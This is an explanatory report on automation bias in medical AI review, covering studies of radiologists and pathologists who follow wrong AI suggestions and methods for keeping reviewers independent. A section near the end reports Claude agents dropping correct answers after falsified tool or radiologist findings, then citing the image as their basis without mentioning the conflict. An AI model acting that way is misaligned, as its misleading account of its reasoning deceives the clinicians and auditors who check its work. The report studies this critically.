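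The set-up also gave the radiologists good reason to trust the AI, which made ten correct suggestions in a row and was then wrong in 30% of cases. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its errors, which may not resemble those of real software. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists will follow a wrong suggestion when they have the image in front of them, but it is a poor guide to how often they do so in a clinic.

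### When the software misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used commercial software from Lunit, including its real errors. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with the software, which marked every area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes both times. The software correctly marked 26 cancers, missed 14, raised false alarms on 14 healthy women and correctly left six others unmarked.

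Without AI, the median reader found ten of the 14 cancers that the software missed (71% sensitivity), but with AI only five or six (39%). The readers did better with AI on the 14 false alarms. The median reader correctly cleared three of these women alone (21% specificity) and five or six with the software's help (39%).

The absence of a mark therefore misled these readers more than a wrong mark did, probably because it takes more effort to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and dismiss it as harmless within seconds. To find a cancer the software missed, she has to search the whole image as thoroughly as if she had no software, and clinics buy the software partly to save her that work.

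The eye tracking partly fits this explanation. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that correct suggestions did not change how the readers looked at the images.

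In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their detection of cancer improved. But this narrower search becomes dangerous when the cancer is in an area the software did not mark.

But the differences that Taib and colleagues measured are tiny. Readers took a median of 25 seconds over a case with no marks, so a difference of 0.03 fixations per second adds up to less than one fixation per case. That alone seems unlikely to have made the median reader miss four or five cancers out of 14. Some readers may have skipped the one spot that mattered, which an average for the whole image would not show. Others may have looked straight at the tumour, found it doubtful and deferred to the AI, which had not marked it.

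### Giving way on doubtful images

A Swedish study suggests that radiologists do defer to AI on images they have already found suspicious. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Three breast radiologists shared the double reading and the consensus discussions, first without AI and six weeks later with Lunit's software.

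In the AI session, individual readers cleared 168 mammograms that they had flagged before and flagged only six that they had cleared before. They had given 161 of the 168 a suspicion score of 3 out of 5, so they had seen something but were unsure about it. They changed their minds more often about distorted or asymmetrical tissue than about calcium deposits, which are easier to see.

The radiologists were often right to give way. Of the 168 women, 111 were healthy and 57 had cancer. In ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, a much larger share would be healthy. After the consensus discussions, the radiologists with AI found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it. Their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while their specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

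These results also suggest a less alarming explanation for part of what Taib and colleagues found. When radiologists first read the Swedish mammograms in normal screening, they caught 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the test without AI, the study radiologists caught more cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how many of the women had cancer and became more willing to flag mammograms. The researchers had set the software's cut-off to match radiologists in ordinary screening, so using it moved the readers back towards their usual threshold for flagging.

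Similarly, the British readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone, which would explain why they found fewer of the missed cancers and cleared more of the healthy women. All ten also did the round without AI first, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the software from the effect of taking the test a second time. But a general reluctance would not explain why the readers' eye movements changed only when the software was wrong. Sánchez classes results from reading experiments like these as signals, which suggest a hypothesis but do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

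### Why false alarms misled one group and not the other

Dratsch's radiologists often followed suggestions that were too high, whereas Taib's readers handled false alarms better with AI than without it. The form of the output probably explains part of the difference. Dratsch's system gave a finished answer for the whole mammogram, which a radiologist could simply accept. Taib's readers used Lunit's software, which marked and scored areas, so they still had to decide whether to recall the woman.

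A reader who knows the scale may even take a low score as a sign that the marked spot is probably harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software made three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues treated a mammogram as flagged only if it scored 40 or more, so by their rule this one would have counted as clear.

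The two studies also had different readers. Taib's were screening specialists, and in Dratsch's experiment the very experienced radiologists were the least likely to follow an AI category that was too high.

Both test sets contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see. The systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled retrospective studies of screening mammograms, most of which measured the accuracy of the software alone. At a high threshold, the program Transpara missed a cancer in about 0.12% of examinations and raised a false alarm in about 11%. In Taib's test set, misses and false alarms each made up 23% of the cases.

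Together, the two results give a rough estimate of the possible harm. If the software misses 1.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and this lowers a reader's chance of finding each of them by 32 percentage points, she will miss about 0.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than she would have without the software. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than ordinary double reading, so a programme could have a loss of this size and still find more cancers overall. The true loss may well be lower, because some of the missed cancers were not visible on the image, and it could differ for other software.

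Taib and colleagues want vendors to set thresholds that leave as few cancers as possible unmarked. In the pooled studies, however, the lowest Transpara threshold reduced missed cancers to 0.02% of examinations but raised false alarms to 72%. Taib's readers also spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none. If most healthy women have a mark, radiologists have little reason to take any single mark seriously.

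### False alarms on brain scans

A brain aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how radiologists respond when software marks an aneurysm that does not exist. Nine radiologists read 20 scans of brain arteries twice, once with commercial software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans, usually on a looped or naturally widened vessel that looks like an aneurysm.

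Each radiologist read some scans with AI first and others without it first, so practice is less likely to explain the results than in Taib's study. As in Dratsch's experiment, the researchers began by building trust in the software, in this case by showing the radiologists five examples in which it was right. They also told the radiologists to look at the software's marks before the original images.

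The table shows how the radiologists judged the falsely marked vessels, with 30 ratings for each group of three.

| Experience | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" without AI | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" with AI | Advised a follow-up MRI without AI | Advised a follow-up MRI with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, a year or less in neuroradiology | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
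| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Only the change among the residents was statistically significant. Most of the ratings that rose were for vessels that the same radiologist had confidently called normal without AI, so the software had introduced doubt. The neuroradiologists' total did not change, which is encouraging, but with only three people in each group, the study cannot prove that specialists are unaffected by AI errors.

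The residents mostly treated the false alarm as a reason to investigate. They advised 12 more MRI scans but still advised catheter angiography, an invasive test with its own risks, only once. When the software was right, it raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. Most of the radiologists thought missing an aneurysm was much worse than following up a false alarm, and on that view the residents were better off with the software.

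Some follow-up advice had little to do with whether radiologists believed the software. Two radiologists told the researchers they would feel compelled to follow up a marked vessel for legal reasons even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Another said that a mark worries the doctor who ordered the scan, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. Legal caution cannot fully explain the residents' results, because the residents also changed their ratings of whether an aneurysm was there.

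### Agreeing with an error and being led into it

If the software marks a harmless loop as an aneurysm and a radiologist reports an aneurysm there, she may have followed the software, or she may have made the same mistake on her own because the loop looks like an aneurysm. Her report won't show which happened. To tell, a researcher has to know what she would have concluded without the software.

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, to diagnose 658 lung cases with and without a program called PulmoFoundation. They randomised which condition came first and left a four-week break in between. This produced 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, and the program displayed a wrong answer in 120 of them.

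| Diagnosis without AI | Diagnosis with the program's wrong answer on display | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Same error as the program | 12 |
| Wrong | Same error as the program | 81 |
| Right or wrong | Right | 26 |
| Right or wrong | A different error | 1 |

The pathologists' diagnoses matched the program's error in 93 of the 120 pairs, or 77.5%. Guo and colleagues write that the pathologists "adopted the erroneous label" in these cases. The data do not support that for 81 of the 93, because the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Some tissue is hard for both people and software to read. In the other 12 cases, the pathologist went from a right diagnosis without AI to the program's wrong one.

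Some of the other 81 may be harmful. A pathologist who looks at a difficult case again will sometimes correct herself, and she is less likely to do so if the program gives the same wrong answer. Where a task had more than two possible answers, she could also have switched from her own wrong diagnosis to the program's.

Guo and colleagues also divide the 12 by all 5,264 pairs and report harm in 0.2% of them. This figure is low mainly because the program was seldom wrong. A wrong answer can cause a misdiagnosis only if the pathologist would otherwise have been right, and the table allows for at most 39 such cases (the 12, the 26 and the one). The pathologist therefore gave up a right diagnosis for the program's wrong one in at least 31% of them. A hospital could use the 0.2% to estimate total harm while the program stays this accurate. The 31% would be more useful if the program started to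 make more errors.

Even the 12 may include some ordinary inconsistency, since people who read the same slide twice do not always agree with themselves. Across the whole trial, pathologists went from right to wrong in 32 pairs, and in at least 19 of those the program was displaying the correct answer. With AI, 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right, and overall accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%.

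In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted changed answers directly. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

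In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the participant switched to the software's side of the line. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, or 7% of all the estimates made with AI. Yet the estimates became more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Whether the AI helped or harmed these participants depends on whether one measures the size of their errors or how often they ended up on the wrong side of the line.

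The 7% is a better measure of errors caused by the software than the 77.5%, but it has two weaknesses. It is a share of all estimates, including those where the software was right and could not have misled anyone, so it understates how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. It may also overstate the software's influence, because nobody repeated the task without AI. Some participants whose first estimate was close to 25% would have crossed that threshold the second time anyway. Much of the gap between 7% in this experiment and 0.2% in the lung trial is due to the software, since Rosbach's program made substantial errors on about half of the images.

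Counting only changed verdicts also misses smaller shifts. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the participant's earlier estimate and the software's, with weights of 0.55 and 0.44. Participants moved almost halfway towards the software, often without changing their verdict. For the half of the images that they had only ten seconds to assess, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The time limit did not make them replace correct judgements with wrong ones more often, but when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without the limit.

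Colleagues can also lead a reviewer into an error. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists' second readings of mammograms after a first reading by either AI or another radiologist. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading had come from AI. These radiologists were more sceptical of AI than of their colleagues, whereas players in the trust game followed advice labelled as coming from an AI. The radiologists also dismissed a few correct AI flags, and overall accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms.

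### What experience protects against

Less experienced readers tend to gain more from AI when it is right and to lose more when it is wrong. In the lung trial, accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points among junior pathologists and by 4.4 among senior ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes another study, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 and very experienced ones 1.2 on Dratsch's measure of how strongly readers followed categories that were too high.

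More experienced doctors rely on AI less, but they still rely on it. Rosbach and colleagues measured pathologists' reliance on a scale from 0, for ignoring the software, to 1, for adopting its answer completely. The average was 0.51, and each step up in experience (roughly five years) lowered it by only 0.06. They warn that experienced pathologists may also make too little use of good advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with manipulated cases. Senior radiologists who saw the AI's output with a heatmap explaining it still made a biased decision in about one case in six, and junior radiologists with the same heatmaps did so in one in five.

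Experience probably helps more with false alarms than with missed findings. A neuroradiologist knows what a harmless loop looks like and can dismiss a mark on it. Noticing an unmarked tumour depends on searching the whole image and trusting one's own doubts, and long practice doesn't guarantee either. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience, yet with AI they found only about half as many of the cancers it missed as they had alone. In the aneurysm study, many radiologists assumed the software was tuned to catch nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss.

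None of these experiments compared junior and senior readers on findings that the software had missed, so this difference is an inference from separate studies. If the inference is right, a rule like MASAI's, which let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone, will do more to prevent needless recalls than to catch cancers that the software scored low.

Long experience with one good program may even make a radiologist less careful. Hall quotes an editorial on Taib's study by Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, who warns that experienced radiologists used to a system that performs well might not notice when a software update changes its performance.

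## Attempts to keep the reviewer's judgement independent

Experience protects reviewers only partly, so researchers have tried changing what reviewers see, when they see it and how much work it takes to disagree. Some of these changes reduce one kind of error but not another. Researchers have tested others only on mock jurors or in simulations, which can't show whether a reviewer becomes more accurate.

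### Withholding the outputs most likely to be wrong

Software can withhold its output when that output would probably mislead the reviewer, a method computer scientists call selective prediction. They usually estimate its benefits by simulation, assuming that a reviewer who gets no output decides as she would if there were no software.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. In an online survey, the clinicians worked through nine cases of acute respiratory failure, the first three without AI. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause this condition alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. For the other six cases, a program scored the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100, and three of those six included at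 least one misleading score. One group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading ones.

The table covers only the diseases for which the program's score was misleading.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Misleading score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that were correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diseases present but not diagnosed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
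| Diseases absent but diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Diseases present but not treated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diseases absent but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI, but only because clinicians stopped diagnosing diseases patients did not have. They still missed about as many real diseases as clinicians who saw the wrong scores. The rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant, but the rise in untreated disease from 31% to 42% was. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this illness.

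The clinicians should have known that the message was neutral, because they had to confirm before continuing that the program "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still read it as a sign that the disease was absent. Clinicians may also have focused on the other diseases because those scores were still visible. If a breathless patient has a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, heart failure already explains the breathlessness, so the clinician has less reason to look for a second cause.

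When a disease is rare, an abstention should often make a reviewer more suspicious that the person has it. Suppose the software in the invented screening example withheld its result for 20% of the sick people and 5% of the healthy ones, because sick people more often have borderline scores. Of the 5,090 people without a result, 120 (2.4%) would have the disease, four times the rate among everyone screened. A message that gave this figure might work better than "the model defers to you", but this experiment didn't include one.

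A hospital would also find it harder to choose which outputs to withhold. Jabbour and colleagues knew the patients' true diagnoses, so they could hide every misleading score, along with a few correct ones for realism. A program in clinical use has to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would still display errors with low estimated uncertainty.

Prior experience with decision-support software may help. Withholding the scores raised untreated disease by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such software before, compared with 13 points among those who had not. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

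### Judging before seeing the AI

A reviewer who has not seen the AI's flag cannot follow it. ScreenTrustCAD kept the radiologists' readings separate from the software's until the consensus meeting. It costs less to have one person read the scan and record a conclusion before looking at the software's output, as in PRAIM's safety net. MASAI used this method only in part, because its radiologists looked at the images before seeing the software's marks but already knew its score.

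Research on older computer-aided detection gives some support to this order. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) describes studies in which radiologists could see the program's marks from the start. The radiologists read faster than they did without the program but caught fewer cancers, and a poor program made their readings significantly worse.

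A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the software's answer may still abandon it. The pathology professionals in Rosbach's study had estimated every image alone two weeks earlier, and they still moved almost halfway towards the software's estimates. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* gives an example of a physician who correctly found a cancer but withdrew the finding after seeing that the software had not marked it. A reviewer can also stick to her own first answer and reject a correct alert. She may take less care over the first reading if she knows that the software will check it.

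Recording the radiologist's first judgement at least lets the hospital see whether the radiologist was already wrong, as in most of the lung trial's matching errors, or gave up a correct answer.

Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent takes more reading time, but reviewers don't always have to read everything twice. In PRAIM, radiologists took a second look only when they had cleared a scan that the software rated highly suspicious, and the software gave that rating to about 1.5% of examinations.

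### What jurors think of a second reading

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues have studied a different reason for radiologists to read scans first without AI, the risk of being found liable in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged invented malpractice cases, including one in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

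*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag for a brain bleed, after which the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when he had read it first without AI and then again with it.

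The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions and the patient suffered the same injury. The experiment therefore shows that jurors regard two readings as more careful, but it did not test whether two readings catch more bleeds. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein calls two readings a possible safeguard but says that their effect on diagnosis needs more research. The jurors also never judged a radiologist who found the bleed unaided and then deferred to an AI that had missed it. In a lawsuit over such a case, a record of the first reading might help the patient's lawyer more than the radiologist.

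Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that the American findings concern lay jurors, while in some other legal systems court-appointed experts determine liability.

Fear of a lawsuit can affect how radiologists read an X-ray. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. The first round had no AI. In the other three, the researchers supplied invented AI results, 12 of them wrong. In one of these rounds, they told the radiologists that the hospital record would not keep the AI's result. In the other two, they said it would, and in one of those a box also outlined the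 suspicious area.

| Round | Cancers missed when the AI called them normal (4 scans) | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI called them abnormal (8 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Bernstein and colleagues conclude that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when a record of the disagreement is kept. This is plausible, and it fits what the radiologists in the aneurysm study said about legal caution. But the analysis included only five radiologists, so each figure in the right-hand column is based on 40 readings. The gap between 86.0% and 80.5% is about two readings. The corresponding difference in missed cancers was not significant. Deleting the AI's output would also destroy the evidence a hospital needs to check whether its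 reviewers are following the AI's errors.

### Telling reviewers how often the software is wrong

Jurors became more lenient towards the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. According to Brown University, in a case where both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third after they heard the AI's false omission rate. This is the share of cases cleared by the software that turn out to have the disease.

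These people were assigning blame after the event, and the evidence on reviewers who still have to decide is more limited. Skitka's students chose sensibly between the computer and the gauges when given both error rates, but they were not reading images. In the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists knew before each AI round that the program's AUC exceeded 0.85, meaning it would score a patient with cancer higher than a patient without it more than 85% of the time. They still followed many of its wrong results. The second readers in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* also knew the program's stated accuracy. Neither experiment had a comparison group without this information, so neither shows what difference it made.

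General warnings about AI appear to do little to keep reviewers' judgement independent. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some radiologists a video about the pitfalls of medical AI before they read mammograms, while others saw a favourable video, a mixed one or none. Radiologists in all four groups followed both right and wrong AI suggestions.

A reviewer could do more with figures that match the decision in front of her. The positive predictive value is the probability that a flag is right, and the false omission rate is the probability that an unflagged person has the disease. An AUC provides neither probability. Even accurate figures could backfire, because a reviewer who learns that few unflagged people have the disease (only about one in 1,600 in the invented screening example) may search unflagged scans less carefully.

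### Setting the threshold for rare conditions

Because more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, software could clear the least suspicious ones and leave radiologists more time for the rest. A scan cleared this way gets no human review, so the threshold for clearing scans determines which women depend on the software alone.

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated this with 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre, of which 864 were from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. At a threshold of 0.20, the open-source program Mirai would have cleared 85,220 mammograms, or 75%. These included 223 cancers. Radiologists had also missed 82 of them, so Mirai would have cleared 141 cancers that were caught in ordinary practice.

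Radiologists might recover some of that loss among the mammograms they still read, because they would have fewer to read and would expect cancer more often. If they found 30% of the 66 cancers they had previously missed in that group, the net loss would be 121. The researchers stress that the 30% is hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Threshold | Mammograms no radiologist reads | Cancers lost that radiologists had caught | Net change in missed cancers if radiologists find 10% of those they used to miss | The same if they find 30% |
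|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 17 more | 9 fewer |
| 0.10 | 56% | 75 | 65 more | 45 more |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 134 more | 121 more |

At the lowest of these thresholds, the plan could either save lives or lead to more deaths, depending on a number that nobody has measured. A threshold of 0.20 gives the best balance of sensitivity and specificity under a standard formula, which weights the two equally regardless of how much more harm a missed cancer does than a false alarm. Using that threshold would have spared up to 5,803 healthy women a recall, 63% of all the false alarms at the centre. But radiologists who expect more cancer may recall more of the healthy women whose scans they still read, as Al-Bazzaz's readers did, which would reduce the benefit.

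### Explanations

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in all. They conclude that explanations of how software reached a result, which developers often hope will help people notice errors, can make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to make decisions more accurate. Explanations that were very technical or too simple could even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. The review left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, so it may have missed some explanation methods that do better.

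Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues compared three levels of explanation in mammography. One group of radiologists got only a suggested category for each breast, a second could also open a heatmap showing suspicious areas, and a third had both the heatmap and the image features behind the suggestion. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. The added information had little effect on how far radiologists followed the suggestions. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, so they may not have been typical.

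A heatmap shows which part of the image influenced the software. If it highlights normal-looking tissue, the radiologist still has to decide for herself whether that tissue is cancerous.

The box in the chest X-ray experiment appears to have worked better. When boxes were in use, radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers that the AI had called normal, compared with 33.0% when they were not. Those scans had no box themselves, since the AI had found nothing to mark, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other scans saved effort, which the radiologists could then spend on searching the unmarked ones. However, the box round always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the images for the fourth time, and the difference amounts to two or three readings out of 20.

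Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people trust automation too readily when it is hard to verify. By that reasoning, an explanation is useful to the extent that it makes checking easier. A box around a spot makes that spot easier to check, but neither a box nor a heatmap makes it easier to confirm that an unmarked image is clear.

### The cost of correcting an error

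*Bias in the Loop* is the experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and either accepted the value an AI had copied from them or flagged it as wrong. Some participants also had to type in the right number whenever they flagged an error, and this group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference.

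Whether the AI's first three values were all correct or all wrong also made little difference. This is a little surprising, because Dratsch and Kim both began their experiments with correct suggestions to build trust. People's existing attitudes predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured.

Checking a table is much easier than making a diagnosis, because the right number is on the page and anyone who looks for it can be certain whether the AI copied it correctly. A radiologist may study a shadow for minutes and still be unsure. She also faces larger consequences for a mistake, which could make her more careful or more inclined to defer. A hospital can therefore infer little from the size of the effect, but the mechanism probably still applies, because agreeing with medical software takes one click, while disagreeing can mean writing a justification or calling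 a colleague.

Romeo and Conti recommend making people put more effort into verification, which seems to contradict this result, but it matters which choices require the effort. Requiring every reviewer to record what she sees before she accepts or rejects a flag adds the same work to both choices, whereas requiring a reason only for rejection makes it easier to agree. The European Society of Breast Imaging advises that radiologists need not explain why they overruled a finding, which avoids this problem but leaves no record of their reasons. A hospital could keep a record without favouring agreement by requiring one short reason for either decision, though after a few hundred cases people may well start pasting in the same sentence.

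### A second AI as the reviewer

A second AI system could check the first one's flags without fatigue or fear of lawsuits, but it could still defer to them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four of Anthropic's Claude models as agents, which could call other programs while they worked. Each agent answered up to 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images from the image alone. It then received a finding that contradicted the correct answer, and answered again. The finding was presented either as output from an image-analysis tool that the agent had called or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

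| Model | Questions first answered correctly | Answer abandoned after a false tool result | Answer abandoned after a false statement attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

The newest models mostly resisted the tool and deferred to the supposed radiologist. Part of that resistance is only apparent, because Sonnet 5 never called the tool in seven of its 15 cases and so never saw the false result. The two versions also differed in more than the source. The tool returned structured data on request, while the radiologist's statement arrived as ordinary text, much as a user's own claim would. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference mattered. They had planned to use 251 questions.

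The agents' written reasons are more worrying for auditing such a reviewer. When agents gave up a correct answer, they almost never mentioned a conflict and usually cited the image as their basis. Opus 5 first described a patient's diaphragm as normally domed, then reported that the dome was gone after reading the false statement. Someone who saw only the second answer would think Opus 5 had reached the same conclusion as the statement independently. Instructing the models to verify the tool's findings against the image reduced the number of abandoned answers in three of the four models, but the samples were too small to establish the effect.

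Hiding the first system's flag from the second would prevent this deference, but the two could still make the same mistakes, which the audit did not measure. The Norwegian comparison of two versions of one mammography program gives an idea of how large this problem can be. Of the 737 cancers that screening had found, the older version scored 95 below 10 and the newer version 48. Both versions scored 37 of the same cancers below 10, compared with about six expected if their errors had been independent.

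Two versions of one product are probably more alike than two products from different companies. But programs from different companies may still make the same errors, because they may be trained on similar images labelled by doctors who make the same mistakes, and because some tumours barely show on any mammogram. A hospital can test for this by running both programs on old scans with known outcomes and checking, separately for people with and without the disease, whether the programs share more errors than expected by chance.

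### Measuring the review

The override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject, is the easiest measure to collect. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers approve everything, or that the software is nearly always right. The right rate depends on the positive predictive value. In the invented screening example, the careful reviewer rejects 87% of flags and the half-attentive one rejects 43%. But a reviewer who rejected 87% of flags at random would have the same override rate as the careful one, and would reject about 468 of the 540 true cases.

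Overrides need to be compared with outcomes. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 instances in which most of the radiologists disagreed with the software about a fracture in children with brittle bones. The radiologists were right in 76. In 52 of those 76, the software had missed a fracture, so a count of rejected flags would exclude them. Radiologists in the study also agreed with one another more when they used the AI (0.74 compared with 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). They could have been agreeing on correct answers or on the same errors, so agreement among reviewers also needs to be compared with outcomes.

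An institution can test its reviewers more directly by mixing into their work old cases with known answers and deliberately wrong flags. These cases have to include missed findings as well as false marks, since Taib's readers did much worse on missed findings. As in the lung trial, the institution also needs to know how reviewers judge the same cases without the flag.

Planted cases can also mislead if their errors are cruder than real ones, because reviewers' scores will then be too high. If there are too many planted cases, reviewers may realise that they are being tested and become unusually suspicious. Bernstein's team had to exclude one of its six radiologists for partly seeing through the experiment. With few planted cases, the result is very uncertain. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 wrong flags scores 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%.

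Timing reviews can identify reviewers who confirm files faster than anyone could read them. Longer times are hard to interpret, because an expert may need only seconds to dismiss a harmless mark, and a long review may only mean that the reviewer was interrupted. If managers set a minimum time, staff can leave the file open until it has passed. Timing reviews also won't identify a reviewer who looks carefully, doubts the flag and follows it anyway, as some of Taib's readers may have done.

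## Diabetic eye screening without a reviewing doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result that no doctor has to interpret. It was the first such system the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* lists two other systems with US clearance, EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

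Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. It can cause blindness, but patients often notice nothing in the early stages, so American guidelines recommend an eye examination every year. Fewer than half of people with diabetes follow this schedule, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The software lets a primary-care clinic test patients during an ordinary visit.

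### Three possible results

A member of staff with four hours' training takes two photographs of each eye. The software first checks whether the photographs are sharp enough and show the right parts of the retina. Separate detectors then look for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another program combines their outputs to determine whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy. This means moderate or worse retinopathy, or swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema), in at least one eye.

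If the answer is yes, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it is no, the patient should be screened again in 12 months, according to the result wording given in the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018). If the photographs are unusable, staff retake them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, says that a patient who still has no result after the drops should see a specialist, because serious retinopathy or a cataract may be the cause.

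A positive result leads to an independent review by a specialist, who examines the eye itself, can use other instruments, and can overturn the result. A negative result is final, because nobody looks at the photographs and the patient is not screened again for a year.

The FDA called false negatives the main risk and gave two reasons for accepting it. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so the next screening offers another chance to find it, and patients should see an eye specialist regularly about other conditions anyway. The second reason is weak, because clinics want the software because so many patients skip those visits.

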